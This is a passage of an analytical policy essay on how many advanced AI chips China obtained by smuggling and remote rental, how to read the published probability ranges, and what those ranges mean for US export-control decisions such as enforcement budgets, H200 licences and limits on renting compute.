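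The official 2025 figure was below Epoch AI's range for 2024 alone, which starts at 66,000 chips, but inside the much wider CNAS range, which starts at 17,000. The comparison favours Epoch AI's narrower range, since officials later moved toward it. But they may have counted only chips they could confirm. A confirmed count of 25,000 is compatible with a total of 100,000 or more, just as 600 documented chips are compatible with a total of several hundred thousand.

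### Rented chips

There is more new evidence on remote access than on smuggling. ChinaTalk's November 2026 model of Chinese compute puts remote access at about a fifth of the total, down from more than a third in April. It estimates that about 1.2 million H100e of rented capacity is suitable for training the most advanced models, which is within the April range of 600,000 to 1.8 million and close to the median of 1,026,000.

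The April estimate fits less well once the dates match. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI data, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam that probably have Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Subtracting these from 1.2 million leaves about 500,000 at the end of 2025, which is half the April estimate's median and just below its range. The subtraction is rough because the 1.2 million leaves out clusters of 2,000 chips or fewer and because some of the capacity at the tracked sites may serve other customers. Even so, the April estimate probably included compute that was not yet running.

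The same figures imply a national total of roughly 6 million H100e, if 1.2 million is about a fifth of China's compute. That is more than twice ChinaTalk's April estimate of 2.8 million. Some of the increase is new hardware. Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026, converted at 2.5 H100e per B300, is about 800,000 H100e of new chips, or 1.5 million at the top of his range. Subtracting those chips and the 700,000 H100e of new rented capacity leaves between 3.8 million and 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2025.

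That total falls within the April range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but its parts fall outside their ranges. With 500,000 H100e rented, at least 3.3 million must have been in China, while the high ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for legal, smuggled and domestic chips add up to only 3.0 million. The April model would then have overestimated remote access and underestimated chips inside China, and the two errors would have partly cancelled in the total.

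This inference depends on a rounded figure for remote access's share of China's compute. If that share were a quarter, the total for November would be 4.8 million, and the chips inside China at the end of 2025 would fall to between 2.1 and 2.8 million, which is within the April ranges. The new model may also use a different definition of compute. ChinaTalk calls its new numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

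Some of the other new evidence doesn't show whether chips were rented or smuggled. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models that he attributes to training on Blackwell chips. Fernholz points out that the chips could have been in an offshore data centre. The finding is evidence that Chinese developers could use Blackwells, but it doesn't show how many there were or where they were.

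### Which ranges held

| April estimate | Range | Standing at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, smuggled chips through 2025 | 294,000–1.6 million H100e | Held, with the bottom in doubt if the Megaspeed allegation is confirmed |
| ChinaTalk, smuggled chips through 2025 | 194,000–1.3 million H100e | Held, with the bottom in more doubt |
| ChinaTalk, remote access | 600,000–1.8 million H100e | In doubt, probably too high for its date |
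| ChinaTalk, national total | 1.8–4.8 million H100e | Held, with a median that now looks low |
| CNAS, smuggled chips in 2024 | 17,000–772,000 chips | Not tested, because the new totals do not separate 2024 |

The SemiAnalysis figure does not belong in any of these rows because it can be read in two ways. One reading would put the true number above both smuggling ranges, and the other would put it inside Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis could settle which reading is right by publishing the number of chips and the date its count ends. The two million chips that Fernholz attributes to Epoch AI should count against the April range only if Epoch AI publishes that figure as an estimate of smuggling.

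## What does a 90% interval claim, and how often are such intervals right?

Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled compute, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, contains the middle 90% of the simulated totals. *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI's documentation for a similar set of estimates, says that "there is also some guesswork involved" in setting the inputs.

If the formula is right and the inputs have the probabilities the analyst gave them, there is a 90% chance that the true total lies in the interval, a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, similarly defines an expert's 90% range as one that the expert believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

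### A belief, not a hit rate

Epoch AI calls its range a confidence interval, but in statistics that term usually means something different. Suppose inspectors could visit 100 randomly chosen Chinese data centres and count the chips in each. From the counts they could calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average number of chips per data centre. If they repeated this many times with new random samples, about 90% of their intervals would contain the true average. That rate comes from the random sampling and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about Chinese data centres.

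*Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) warns against interpreting a single 90% confidence interval as having a 90% chance of containing the truth, because the percentage describes the whole series of intervals. A credible interval does give the probability for a single range, but it comes with no guarantee about how often such ranges are right. The only way to learn that is to compare many of an analyst's ranges with the true values.

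A confidence interval contains the true value at its stated rate only if the model behind it is correct. *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) argues that a narrow confidence or credible interval may reflect faulty background assumptions rather than an accurate estimate. It suggests calling such intervals "compatibility intervals", since they show which values are compatible with the assumed model.

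### What the 90% leaves out

The 90% probability does not account for errors in the model itself, such as a missing smuggling route or an oversimplified assumption. Epoch AI's diversion estimate, for example, applies one detection rate to all smuggled compute, although large and small operations are probably detected at different rates. All three smuggling studies use the CNAS range for sales per seller, so a mistake in that range could put the truth outside all three intervals. A probability range also cannot settle disagreements about definitions, such as whether chips rented abroad count as China's.

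An analyst can partly allow for model error. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the interval would then contain the truth half the time. The overall probability that the interval contains the truth is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. The 5% noise in Grunewald and Fist's simulation serves the same purpose.

### The shape inside the range

The CNAS range for 2024, which Epoch AI rounds to 20,000–800,000 chips, shows how much the two ends can hide. A lognormal distribution with those ends has these properties:

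- centre (median) = √(20,000 × 800,000) ≈ 126,000 chips
- spread = ln(800,000 ÷ 20,000) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.12
- mean = median × e^(spread² ÷ 2) ≈ 126,000 × 1.88 ≈ 237,000 chips

The published median is somewhat higher, about 140,000, because the model's output isn't exactly lognormal.

There is only a 15% chance that the true number is above the midpoint of the range, 410,000 chips. Half the probability lies between 59,000 and 270,000, and the most likely value is about 36,000. In the same paper, CNAS (2025) gives another lopsided range, estimating that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 30% of China's inference capacity. The median is 6%, less than half the midpoint of 15.5%.

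The last column of the table shows how much each group of totals contributes to the mean.

| Smuggled chips in 2024 | Probability | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 5% | under 1% |
| 20,000–100,000 | 37% | 9% |
| 100,000–200,000 | 24% | 15% |
| 200,000–400,000 | 19% | 22% |
| 400,000–800,000 | 10% | 24% |
| Above 800,000 | 5% | 30% |

The mean is a better guide than the median to harm that grows in proportion to the number of chips, and to totals over long periods. Ten independent years like 2024 would bring in 2.4 million chips on average, while ten times the median is 1.3 million. If extra chips stop being useful beyond some point, the mean overstates the harm.

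The mean's weakness is that 30% of it comes from totals above 800,000 chips, for which the analyst has the least evidence. Ruling those totals out would lower the mean from 237,000 to 175,000, while the median would fall only to 118,000. An analyst who publishes a mean should therefore explain how the model treats the highest totals.

### How often people's ranges hold the truth

Psychologists have tested people's ranges on questions with known answers since the 1960s. In the usual design, as Moore and Healy describe it, participants answer a question such as "How long is the Nile River?" with a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, and the researchers count how many ranges do. In the studies Moore and Healy review, fewer than half did. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, reports rates as low as 50%.

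*A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, by Alpert and Raiffa, describes one of the earliest studies, which used untrained participants. According to a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), twice as many true values fell outside the participants' 50% ranges as inside.

Experts forecasting in their own field do better than laypeople, but their ranges still miss too often. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* compares the 75% ranges that 93 experts and 1,459 laypeople gave for four outcomes. Well-calibrated ranges would capture three of the four on average, but the experts' ranges captured 1.8 and the laypeople's 0.5.

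Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' predictions for decades, were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident* summarises a New York Federal Reserve study of the same survey. It found that the economists' errors were two to four times as large as their stated uncertainty for forecasts two to four quarters ahead, but smaller than they expected for forecasts of less than three months.

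An analyst might ask a language model to set the ranges instead. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested models on estimation questions whose answers span many orders of magnitude, and their intervals also contained the true answer less often than stated. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, asked models for 95% intervals for the size of an effect. The intervals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contained the true value 46% of the time.

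| Who gave the ranges | Stated probability | Share that held the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in laboratory studies | 90% | 50% or less |
| Alpert and Raiffa's participants | 50% | 33% |
| Experts on COVID-19 | 75% | 46% |
| Laypeople on COVID-19 | 75% | 12% |
| Economic forecasters | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% |

Researchers disagree about why people's 90% ranges are too narrow. Mandelkern and a co-author, who estimate that such ranges contain the true value 40% to 60% of the time, suggest that people trade accuracy for usefulness. A range of 1 million to 1 billion for Britain's population is certainly right, but it is too wide to be useful. *Wide of the Mark* reports an experiment on chance events in which participants knew the odds, and their distributions were too wide. Overconfidence may therefore come less from a habit of drawing narrow ranges than from not knowing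 how the quantity came about, which is usually the case with smuggled chips.

### What improves the ranges

One remedy for overconfidence is to make people consider every possible answer. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided all possible outcomes into ranges and asked participants for the probability of each. In three experiments this made the participants significantly less overconfident. An analyst using this method to estimate sales per Chinese chip seller would give a probability for 0 to 100 chips a year, for 100 to 1,000 and so on, instead of two end points.

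Feedback also helps, but ordinary feedback can be too weak. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews research showing that experts tend to be well calibrated only when they receive consistent and detailed information about their error rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports that the more confident people were, the less they adjusted after learning how accurate they had been. Only feedback that made their errors look 2.5 times as large counteracted the overconfidence.

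Analysts of chip smuggling almost never learn whether their ranges were right, because nobody announces the true total for a year. Even confirmation that one range was right would be weak support for the others. Suppose an analyst is equally likely to be well calibrated or to give 90% ranges that contain the true value only half the time. One correct range raises the probability that the analyst is well calibrated from 50% to 64%, and it takes five independent correct ranges in a row to reach 95%.

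If these estimates are as overconfident as is typical, a published 90% range would really be a 50% range, and the true 90% range would be 2.44 times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate | Published range (H100e) | Range after widening (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, smuggled in 2025 | 176,000–565,000 | 76,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, smuggled through 2025 | 294,000–1.6 million | 87,000–5.4 million |

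ChinaTalk's widened range reaches as high as Epoch AI's range for the same year, 189,000–1.3 million, which is another sign that ChinaTalk's original range was too narrow. Widening Epoch AI's range goes too far in both directions. The bottom of the widened range would be below the roughly 150,000 H100e in known cases, even after discounting doubtful reports. The top would be more than a quarter of all the AI compute sold worldwide, when five American companies own over 70% of it. Known cases and sales records therefore limit how wrong Epoch AI's estimate can be, while participants guessing the length of the Nile have no such evidence.

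### Counting German tanks

Laboratory questions are an imperfect guide to estimating a national stock that a government is trying to hide. Two such stocks from the twentieth century are a closer comparison, and their true sizes eventually became known.

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began estimating German arms production from the markings on captured equipment. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared the estimates with German records after the war. For tanks, the analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured log books, repair records and lists of spare parts.

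The principle is that the highest serial number in a random sample is probably a little below the highest number in use, and the size of the gaps between the sampled numbers shows by how much. Ruggles and Brodie give an example from the moulds that shaped the rubber tyres on a tank's wheels. One manufacturer had numbered its moulds from 1 upward. About 20 of its tyres were on a captured tank, the highest mould number among them was 77, and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so the analysts estimated that the manufacturer had about 80 moulds. The general formula, for a sample of k numbers with a highest value of m, is:

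estimate = m + m ÷ k − 1

With 20 tyres and a highest mould number of 77, the estimate is 79.9 moulds. If each tyre was equally likely to come from any mould, a 90% confidence interval runs from 77 to 89 moulds. The interval's 90% hit rate follows from the sampling and doesn't depend on a judgement about German industry.

British manufacturers then told the analysts how many tyres a mould could make. The analysts estimated from two captured Mark V tanks that Germany was building 270 a month in February 1944. The true number was 276.

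Chassis numbers were harder to use because German factories received blocks of numbers and did not always use all of them. The analysts noticed that the sampled numbers clustered in the lower part of each hundred, and they used that pattern to correct for the unused numbers. The table compares their results with the combined view of American and British intelligence agencies in August 1942.

| Tanks per month | Serial numbers | Intelligence agencies | German records |
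|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The agencies had projected prewar figures forward or worked back from the equipment that German divisions were supposed to have. Ruggles and Brodie write that analysts could find reports to support any rate of output for any factory, so they relied on what seemed reasonable. The agencies estimated tyre output at 900,000 to 1.2 million a month. That range was fairly narrow, but its lower end was almost five times the actual figure of 186,100.

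The analysts also sometimes made large errors when they used serial numbers. They underestimated 1942 assault gun production by 71%, because field teams preferred to record tanks and found no examples of many types. They counted parts to estimate V-1 flying bomb production in June and July 1944, and arrived at 18,000. The factories had probably completed no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal had delayed final assembly.

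### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a December 1957 estimate indicated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service by mid-1960 or mid-1961. Later estimates were lower, but still much too high. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the February 1960 projections with the numbers that analysts later established.

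| Launchers | Actual | Intelligence community | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts attached no probability to the range for mid-1961. But the declassified conclusions, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, record that every agency thought a force of more than 200 unlikely. The lowest estimate, from the Army and Navy, was about 140, or 35 times the true number. The agencies disagreed about where in the range the true number lay, but they shared the assumption that made the whole range too high.

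That assumption concerned Soviet intentions. The analysts had good evidence of missile tests. They calculated how many missiles Moscow would need to threaten American bomber bases and judged that it wanted a "substantial" force. They matched the low end of the range to the output of one factory and the high end to the output of two. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of the first model, which was bulky and hard to handle. A later estimate in the State Department's records lists four launchers at one site.

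By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet missile sites and could confirm none outside the test range. According to the CIA history, estimators concluded that a lack of firm evidence didn't mean a lack of missiles, which was reasonable while American spy planes had seen only part of the Soviet Union. But Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to half a million construction workers, and there was no sign of them.

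Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in early 1961 that the evidence on deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too important.

Satellite photographs and documents from a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, soon provided better evidence. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) cut the estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still a little high. It projected 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force, which had seen the same photographs, still expected about 250.

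### Which of the two do chip estimates resemble?

The tank analysts had data from the stock itself. Each captured tank carried a serial number that depended on how many tanks the factories had built, so the analysts didn't need to know Germany's plans. The missile analysts had data about tests and factories, and had to make assumptions about Soviet plans to estimate the number of launchers.

The estimate of legal chip imports is at least as well founded as the tank counts, because Nvidia records its own sales. Estimates of Huawei's output resemble the V-1 estimate, because they start from parts. Patel and colleagues avoided the V-1 mistake by looking for the scarcest part, which they took to be memory. If another part is scarcer, their figure is too high, as the V-1 estimate was.

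Smuggling estimates are closer to the missile estimates. Analysts have evidence from the stock in a few places, such as the rack in Shanghai that Bloomberg traced by its serial number, but nothing like a random sample. The total depends mostly on a detection rate that nobody has measured, and a lack of evidence doesn't rule out hidden chips, just as it didn't rule out hidden launchers. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't confidently choose between detection rates of 10% and 80%. The smuggling estimates are better supported in one respect, because prosecutors and journalists have documented smuggled chips in China, whereas in early 1960 analysts had not confirmed a single deployed missile outside the test range.

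The smuggling ranges are also wider. The centres of the February 1960 projected ranges were too high by factors of 42 for mid-1961, 8 for mid-1962 and 4 for mid-1963. The intelligence agencies' tank figures were too high by factors of 8, 6 and 4.5. The CNAS range for 2024 extends by a factor of 6.3 on either side of its centre and would have covered three of these six errors. Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025 extends by a factor of 2.3 and would have covered none of them.

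This comparison is harsh, because historians remember these two cases for the size of the errors, and most estimates of hidden stocks are probably better. The comparison also doesn't show that the smuggling figures are too high. Analysts overestimated German tanks and Soviet missiles because they started from what a feared opponent could do or might want. The smuggling models start from cases that came to light, and American officials who relied on such evidence in July 2025 estimated that China had only 25,000 restricted chips, which now looks far too low.

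## What can a policymaker decide on the basis of such a range?

Few officials or legislators read the simulation behind an estimate of smuggled compute. Most read a one-sentence summary in a news story or policy paper, and that summary often uses a different unit or omits the median or the probability.

### How one estimate travelled

Grunewald and Fist asked readers to treat their 2024 estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips as a distribution of possible outcomes rather than a sum of confirmed cases. Quartz repeated the range without the median of 140,000. ChinaTalk reported 17,500 to 780,000 from the same model, counted in H100e instead of chips. Epoch AI gives 20,000 to 800,000 in its text and 17,000 to 772,000 in a table. The last three ranges differ only by rounding and sampling noise. The original range is vaguer because it has no probability attached and "several hundred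 thousand" could mean 300,000 or 800,000.

Within months, Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reported Epoch AI's range in the wrong units. It said that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "advanced Nvidia GPUs" had reached China, but those figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's range for the number of chips is 211,000 to 1.1 million, so the article overstates both ends by roughly 40%. It also omits the median.

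The longest chain starts from the CNAS median of 140,000 smuggled chips. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used that figure in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* to estimate how far ahead American companies would be in 2026 if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China. The paper treats all the smuggled chips as H100s and converts them to 37,000 B300-equivalents, a unit based on a newer Nvidia chip. That was 4% of what American chip companies produced in 2024. IFP assumes smugglers take the same share in 2026, which gives 276,000 B300-equivalents out of 6.89 million.

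IFP calculates that American companies would obtain 31 times as much new compute as Chinese companies without smuggling, and 11.7 times as much with 4% smuggled. In the table below, only the middle row is published by IFP. The other two rows apply the same calculation to the low and high ends of the CNAS range.

| Chips smuggled in 2024 | Share of US output | Smuggled in 2026 (B300-equivalents) | US advantage |
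|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 0.5% | 34,000 | 26 times |
| 140,000 | 4% | 276,000 | 12 times |
| 772,000 | 22% | 1.5 million | 3 times |

Expansión, a Mexican business magazine, then reported IFP's figure of 276,000 as a number of chips. At IFP's conversion rate, that figure equals more than a million H100s.

### Why reuse looks like confirmation

Epoch AI's median is roughly 3% of the world's AI compute, and IFP's assumption is 4% of American output. The two figures are not independent, because IFP's is the CNAS median in another unit and Epoch AI took some of its ranges from the same CNAS model.

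The mistake matters because only independent estimates narrow a range. The CNAS range extends by a factor of about 6.3 on either side of its centre. If three teams had each produced a range that wide from separate evidence, averaging them on a logarithmic scale would shrink the factor to 2.9. If three papers repeat one estimate, the factor stays at 6.3.

Data sets can further hide an estimate's dependence on assumptions. Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate on 29 April 2026 and added it to its data on chip ownership the next day. The changelog records the addition, but someone who downloads the data to calculate China's share of world compute may never learn that the result depends partly on a guess about detection rates.

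Evidence cited in support of an estimate is sometimes about something else. Blaze Media wrote that Will DePue's finding about Blackwell chips supported Epoch AI's estimate, but the finding would be just as consistent with 290,000 as with 1.6 million.

### Does a range cost the analyst trust?

Some writers drop the range because they worry that readers will trust an uncertain figure less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, with or without a statement of its uncertainty. Those who saw a numerical range noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little. A verbal statement that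 the true number might be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more.

Those experiments measured reactions to a single figure. Analysts revise smuggling estimates, sometimes by 30% after one indictment, so reactions to revisions matter too. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) described a hypothetical vaccine to British participants in either certain or uncertain terms, then gave them disappointing news about how well it worked. Those who had heard the certain version lost more trust. An analyst who publishes only "140,000" and later "169,000" probably risks the same loss of trust, though nobody has tested this with chip figures.

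The economist Charles Manski objects to single numbers for a different reason. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020), he argues that stronger conclusions need stronger assumptions, which make the conclusions less credible. An analyst who publishes a point estimate has made those assumptions on the policymaker's behalf and hidden them. His standard example is the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicts a bill's cost ten years ahead as a single figure. He also retells a story in which President Lyndon Johnson dismissed a range that an economist offered him.

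IFP's estimate of 11.7 illustrates Manski's point. The decimal place suggests that the analysts know the lead to within about a percent, but the input they borrowed allows a lead anywhere from 3 to 26.

### How intelligence analysts are told to write it

American intelligence agencies have dealt with the same problem since at least 1951, when they described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility" in an estimate. The analyst Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

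The agencies' current rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), assign each phrase a range of probabilities. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence is separate and depends on how good the sources and reasoning are. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "we are highly confident that an attack is likely" can't tell whether the analyst means a high probability or good sources.

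Epoch AI wrote that smuggling "almost certainly" exceeded 300,000 H100e, but the two ways of combining its two estimates gave probabilities of about 94% and 85%, which both fall in the directive's band for "very likely". An analyst following the directive could write that smuggling very likely exceeded 300,000 H100e, and add in a second sentence that confidence is low because the detection rate is unknown. The CNAS wording, "could have ranged anywhere from", gives neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence.

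### Each side can quote its own end

The main argument against wide ranges is that each side in a political debate can cite the end it prefers. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would be about a fifth of the compute inside China, and at the high end more than half. A company that opposes new controls can accurately cite the low figure, and a senator who wants them can accurately cite the high one.

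Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found that people given a bare numerical range imagined its values distributed in the way that suited their politics. The effect shrank when the researchers explained which values were more likely. An easy remedy for chip estimates is to print the median beside the ends of the range, along with a narrower band that contains half the simulated totals.

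People can also quote selectively when there is no range. In early October 2026 Nvidia said that authorities and the media had found an "insignificant" amount of diversion, tiny compared with what China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, the publicly alleged cases alone come to about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself. Two months later Nvidia's position had changed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that on 3 December Huang conceded that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, "from our customers' customers' customer", but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any.

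### The enforcement budget

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. A legislator can test this by asking whether the best choice would be the same at 290,000 H100e as at 1.6 million.

One such decision is whether to increase the BIS budget. Grunewald and Fist supported the White House's request for $313 million in fiscal 2026, up from $191 million. Over two years, the period that nearly all the smuggling estimates cover, the increase would cost $244 million. Assume for illustration that keeping one H100e out of China is worth $5,000 to the United States, well below the hardware's cost of about $18,000. The increase would then pay for itself if it stopped 48,800 H100e, which is 17% of the smuggling at the low end of the range, 7% at the median and 3% at the high end.

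Nobody knows whether a better-funded BIS could stop 17%, so the case for the increase is weaker at the low end. But chips are only part of the agency's work, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that several of the 2024 cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. One or two such penalties would cover the increase at either end of the range. Grunewald and Fist also calculate, without relying on a national total, that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

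The total matters more for how BIS should spend the money. If Epoch AI's low estimate is right, most of the smuggled chips are already covered by an indictment or investigation, and the agency mainly needs people to finish those cases. If the high estimate is right, most operations are still unknown, and inspectors, data analysts and whistleblower rewards would help more.

### Licences for the H200

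The United States has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since December 2025. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips that companies sought, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the approvals total roughly 880,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling through 2025.

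The table adds them to the compute inside China at the end of 2025, counting 1.4 million H100e of legal imports and domestic chips.

| | If 290,000 were smuggled | If 1.6 million were smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in China, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 3.0 million |
| Increase from the approved chips | 52% | 29% |
| Increase from all the chips sought | 201% | 113% |

The approvals are large at both ends of the range, so someone who objects to a 52% increase is unlikely to accept one of 29%. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, framed his objection in terms of "aggregate computing power" in a letter reported in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, and his argument applies at either figure.

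The range could matter because licensed sales may replace some smuggling, if Chinese firms smuggle chips because they can't buy them legally. Epoch AI's range for 2025 alone runs from 189,000 to 1.3 million H100e. At the low end, licensed chips could replace at most 189,000 H100e of smuggled ones, and China would gain nearly 700,000 H100e. At the high end, licensing could in principle add nothing to China's stock, while the US government would learn where the chips went and collect its planned 25% fee. That best case for licensing requires both a very high smuggling total and buyers who would take an H200 instead of a smuggled B200. The second condition looks doubtful, since buyers on the Chinese market most wanted the B200.

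Apart from smuggling, two things about the licences are uncertain. The first is how many of the approved chips shipped, which Outlook India reports is unclear. None had arrived by May, a Commerce official said in July that shipments were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s. The government could settle this from exporters' records. The second, which an estimate of the total can't settle, is whether some of the buyers are acceptable. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, the intended buyers of 272,000 of the approved chips, are all on a Pentagon list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military.

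### Limits on renting

The November 2026 rule sets a limit of about 800 H100s per data centre. To stay under it, Chinese firms would have to spread their rented compute over about 750 separate, unlinked sites, even at the low end of ChinaTalk's range (600,000 H100e). The rule would therefore restrict them severely at any total in the range.

The rule's effect depends on where Chinese demand goes. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Chinese customers would move from Malaysia to data centres in Northern Virginia, because the rule does not apply inside the United States. They could also turn to smugglers. For Washington, one advantage of rented compute is that the owner can cut it off. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

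The larger risk to the rule may be legal. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this. If a court agreed with the earlier advice, it could strike down the rule whether Chinese firms rent 600,000 H100e or three times as many.

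### The size of the American lead

Claims about the American lead are the most sensitive to the range. The five largest American companies accounted for at least 14 million H100e of the world total at the end of 2025. That is about eight times the compute inside China if smugglers brought in 290,000 H100e, and about five times if they brought in 1.6 million. A policymaker can safely say that American companies are far ahead, but not that they are eight times ahead.

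IFP used its figures to compare policies, and the spread of the estimates could make that comparison misleading. It gives a 4.0-fold American advantage in 2026 if the United States allowed limited sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. At the top of the CNAS range, an export ban with smuggling leaves a threefold advantage, which is worse than the result of the limited legal sales that IFP argues against. At the median, the ban does about three times better than those sales. IFP's preference for a ban thus relies on enforcement keeping smuggling well below the top of the range, so even a policymaker interested only in export policy has reason to care about the enforcement budget.

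### What would a better estimate be worth?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker would do, on average, by learning the answer before choosing. If every possible answer would lead to the same choice, the information has no value for that decision.

Suppose an enforcement programme would stop 10% of smuggling over two years, and each H100e stopped is again valued at $5,000. Three cases can stand in for the full distribution: 290,000 H100e with a probability of one quarter, 660,000 with one half, and 1.6 million with one quarter. This gives the extremes too much weight, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The programme's benefits are $145 million, $330 million or $800 million, and the average is $401 million.

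If the programme costs $244 million, the same as the BIS increase, the average benefit exceeds the cost and the government should go ahead. In the low case, which has a probability of one quarter, the government would lose $99 million. Knowing the true total beforehand would let it avoid that loss, so the knowledge is worth a quarter of $99 million, or about $25 million.

| Cost of the programme | Best choice without more information | Value of knowing the total |
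|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Go ahead | 0 |
| $244 million | Go ahead | $25 million |
| $400 million | Go ahead, barely | $99 million |
| $1 billion | Do not | 0 |

If a programme is cheap enough to be worth having in every case, or too expensive to be worth having in any, the width of the range does not affect the decision. Better information is worth most when the programme's cost is close to its average benefit. Even then, only a perfect answer would be worth $99 million, and a study that merely trimmed the ends of the range would be worth much less.

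A cautious government might also compare the worst mistake it could make under each choice, an approach Manski has recommended. Spending $400 million would waste $255 million in the low case, while not spending it would forgo a net gain of $400 million in the high case, so spending risks the smaller mistake.

The assumption that the programme would stop 10% of smuggling is as uncertain as the estimate of how many chips were smuggled. If the programme stopped only 5%, its average benefit would fall to about $200 million, which is less than the cost of the $244 million version. Finding out whether enforcement works could therefore be more valuable than finding out how many chips were smuggled.

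### Customer checks and transfer notices

Several proposals would replace guesses with records. They differ in which input they would improve, and most apply only to chips sold in future.

Cloud companies are the obvious source of information on remote access. ChinaTalk argues that unless providers are required to identify their customers, the US government can't know how China uses rented compute or how firms get round the existing rules. The November rule partly addresses this. National Law Review explains that if a data centre refuses to supply enough information about its customers' ownership, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese firms have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Their applications could give BIS its first direct count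 of the biggest rentals.

The count would have gaps, because the rule leaves out commercial recommender systems (software that picks videos or products for users) as well as American data centres. Customer checks also cost money, especially for small providers with few compliance staff, and require cloud companies to collect ownership details that customers may consider private. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

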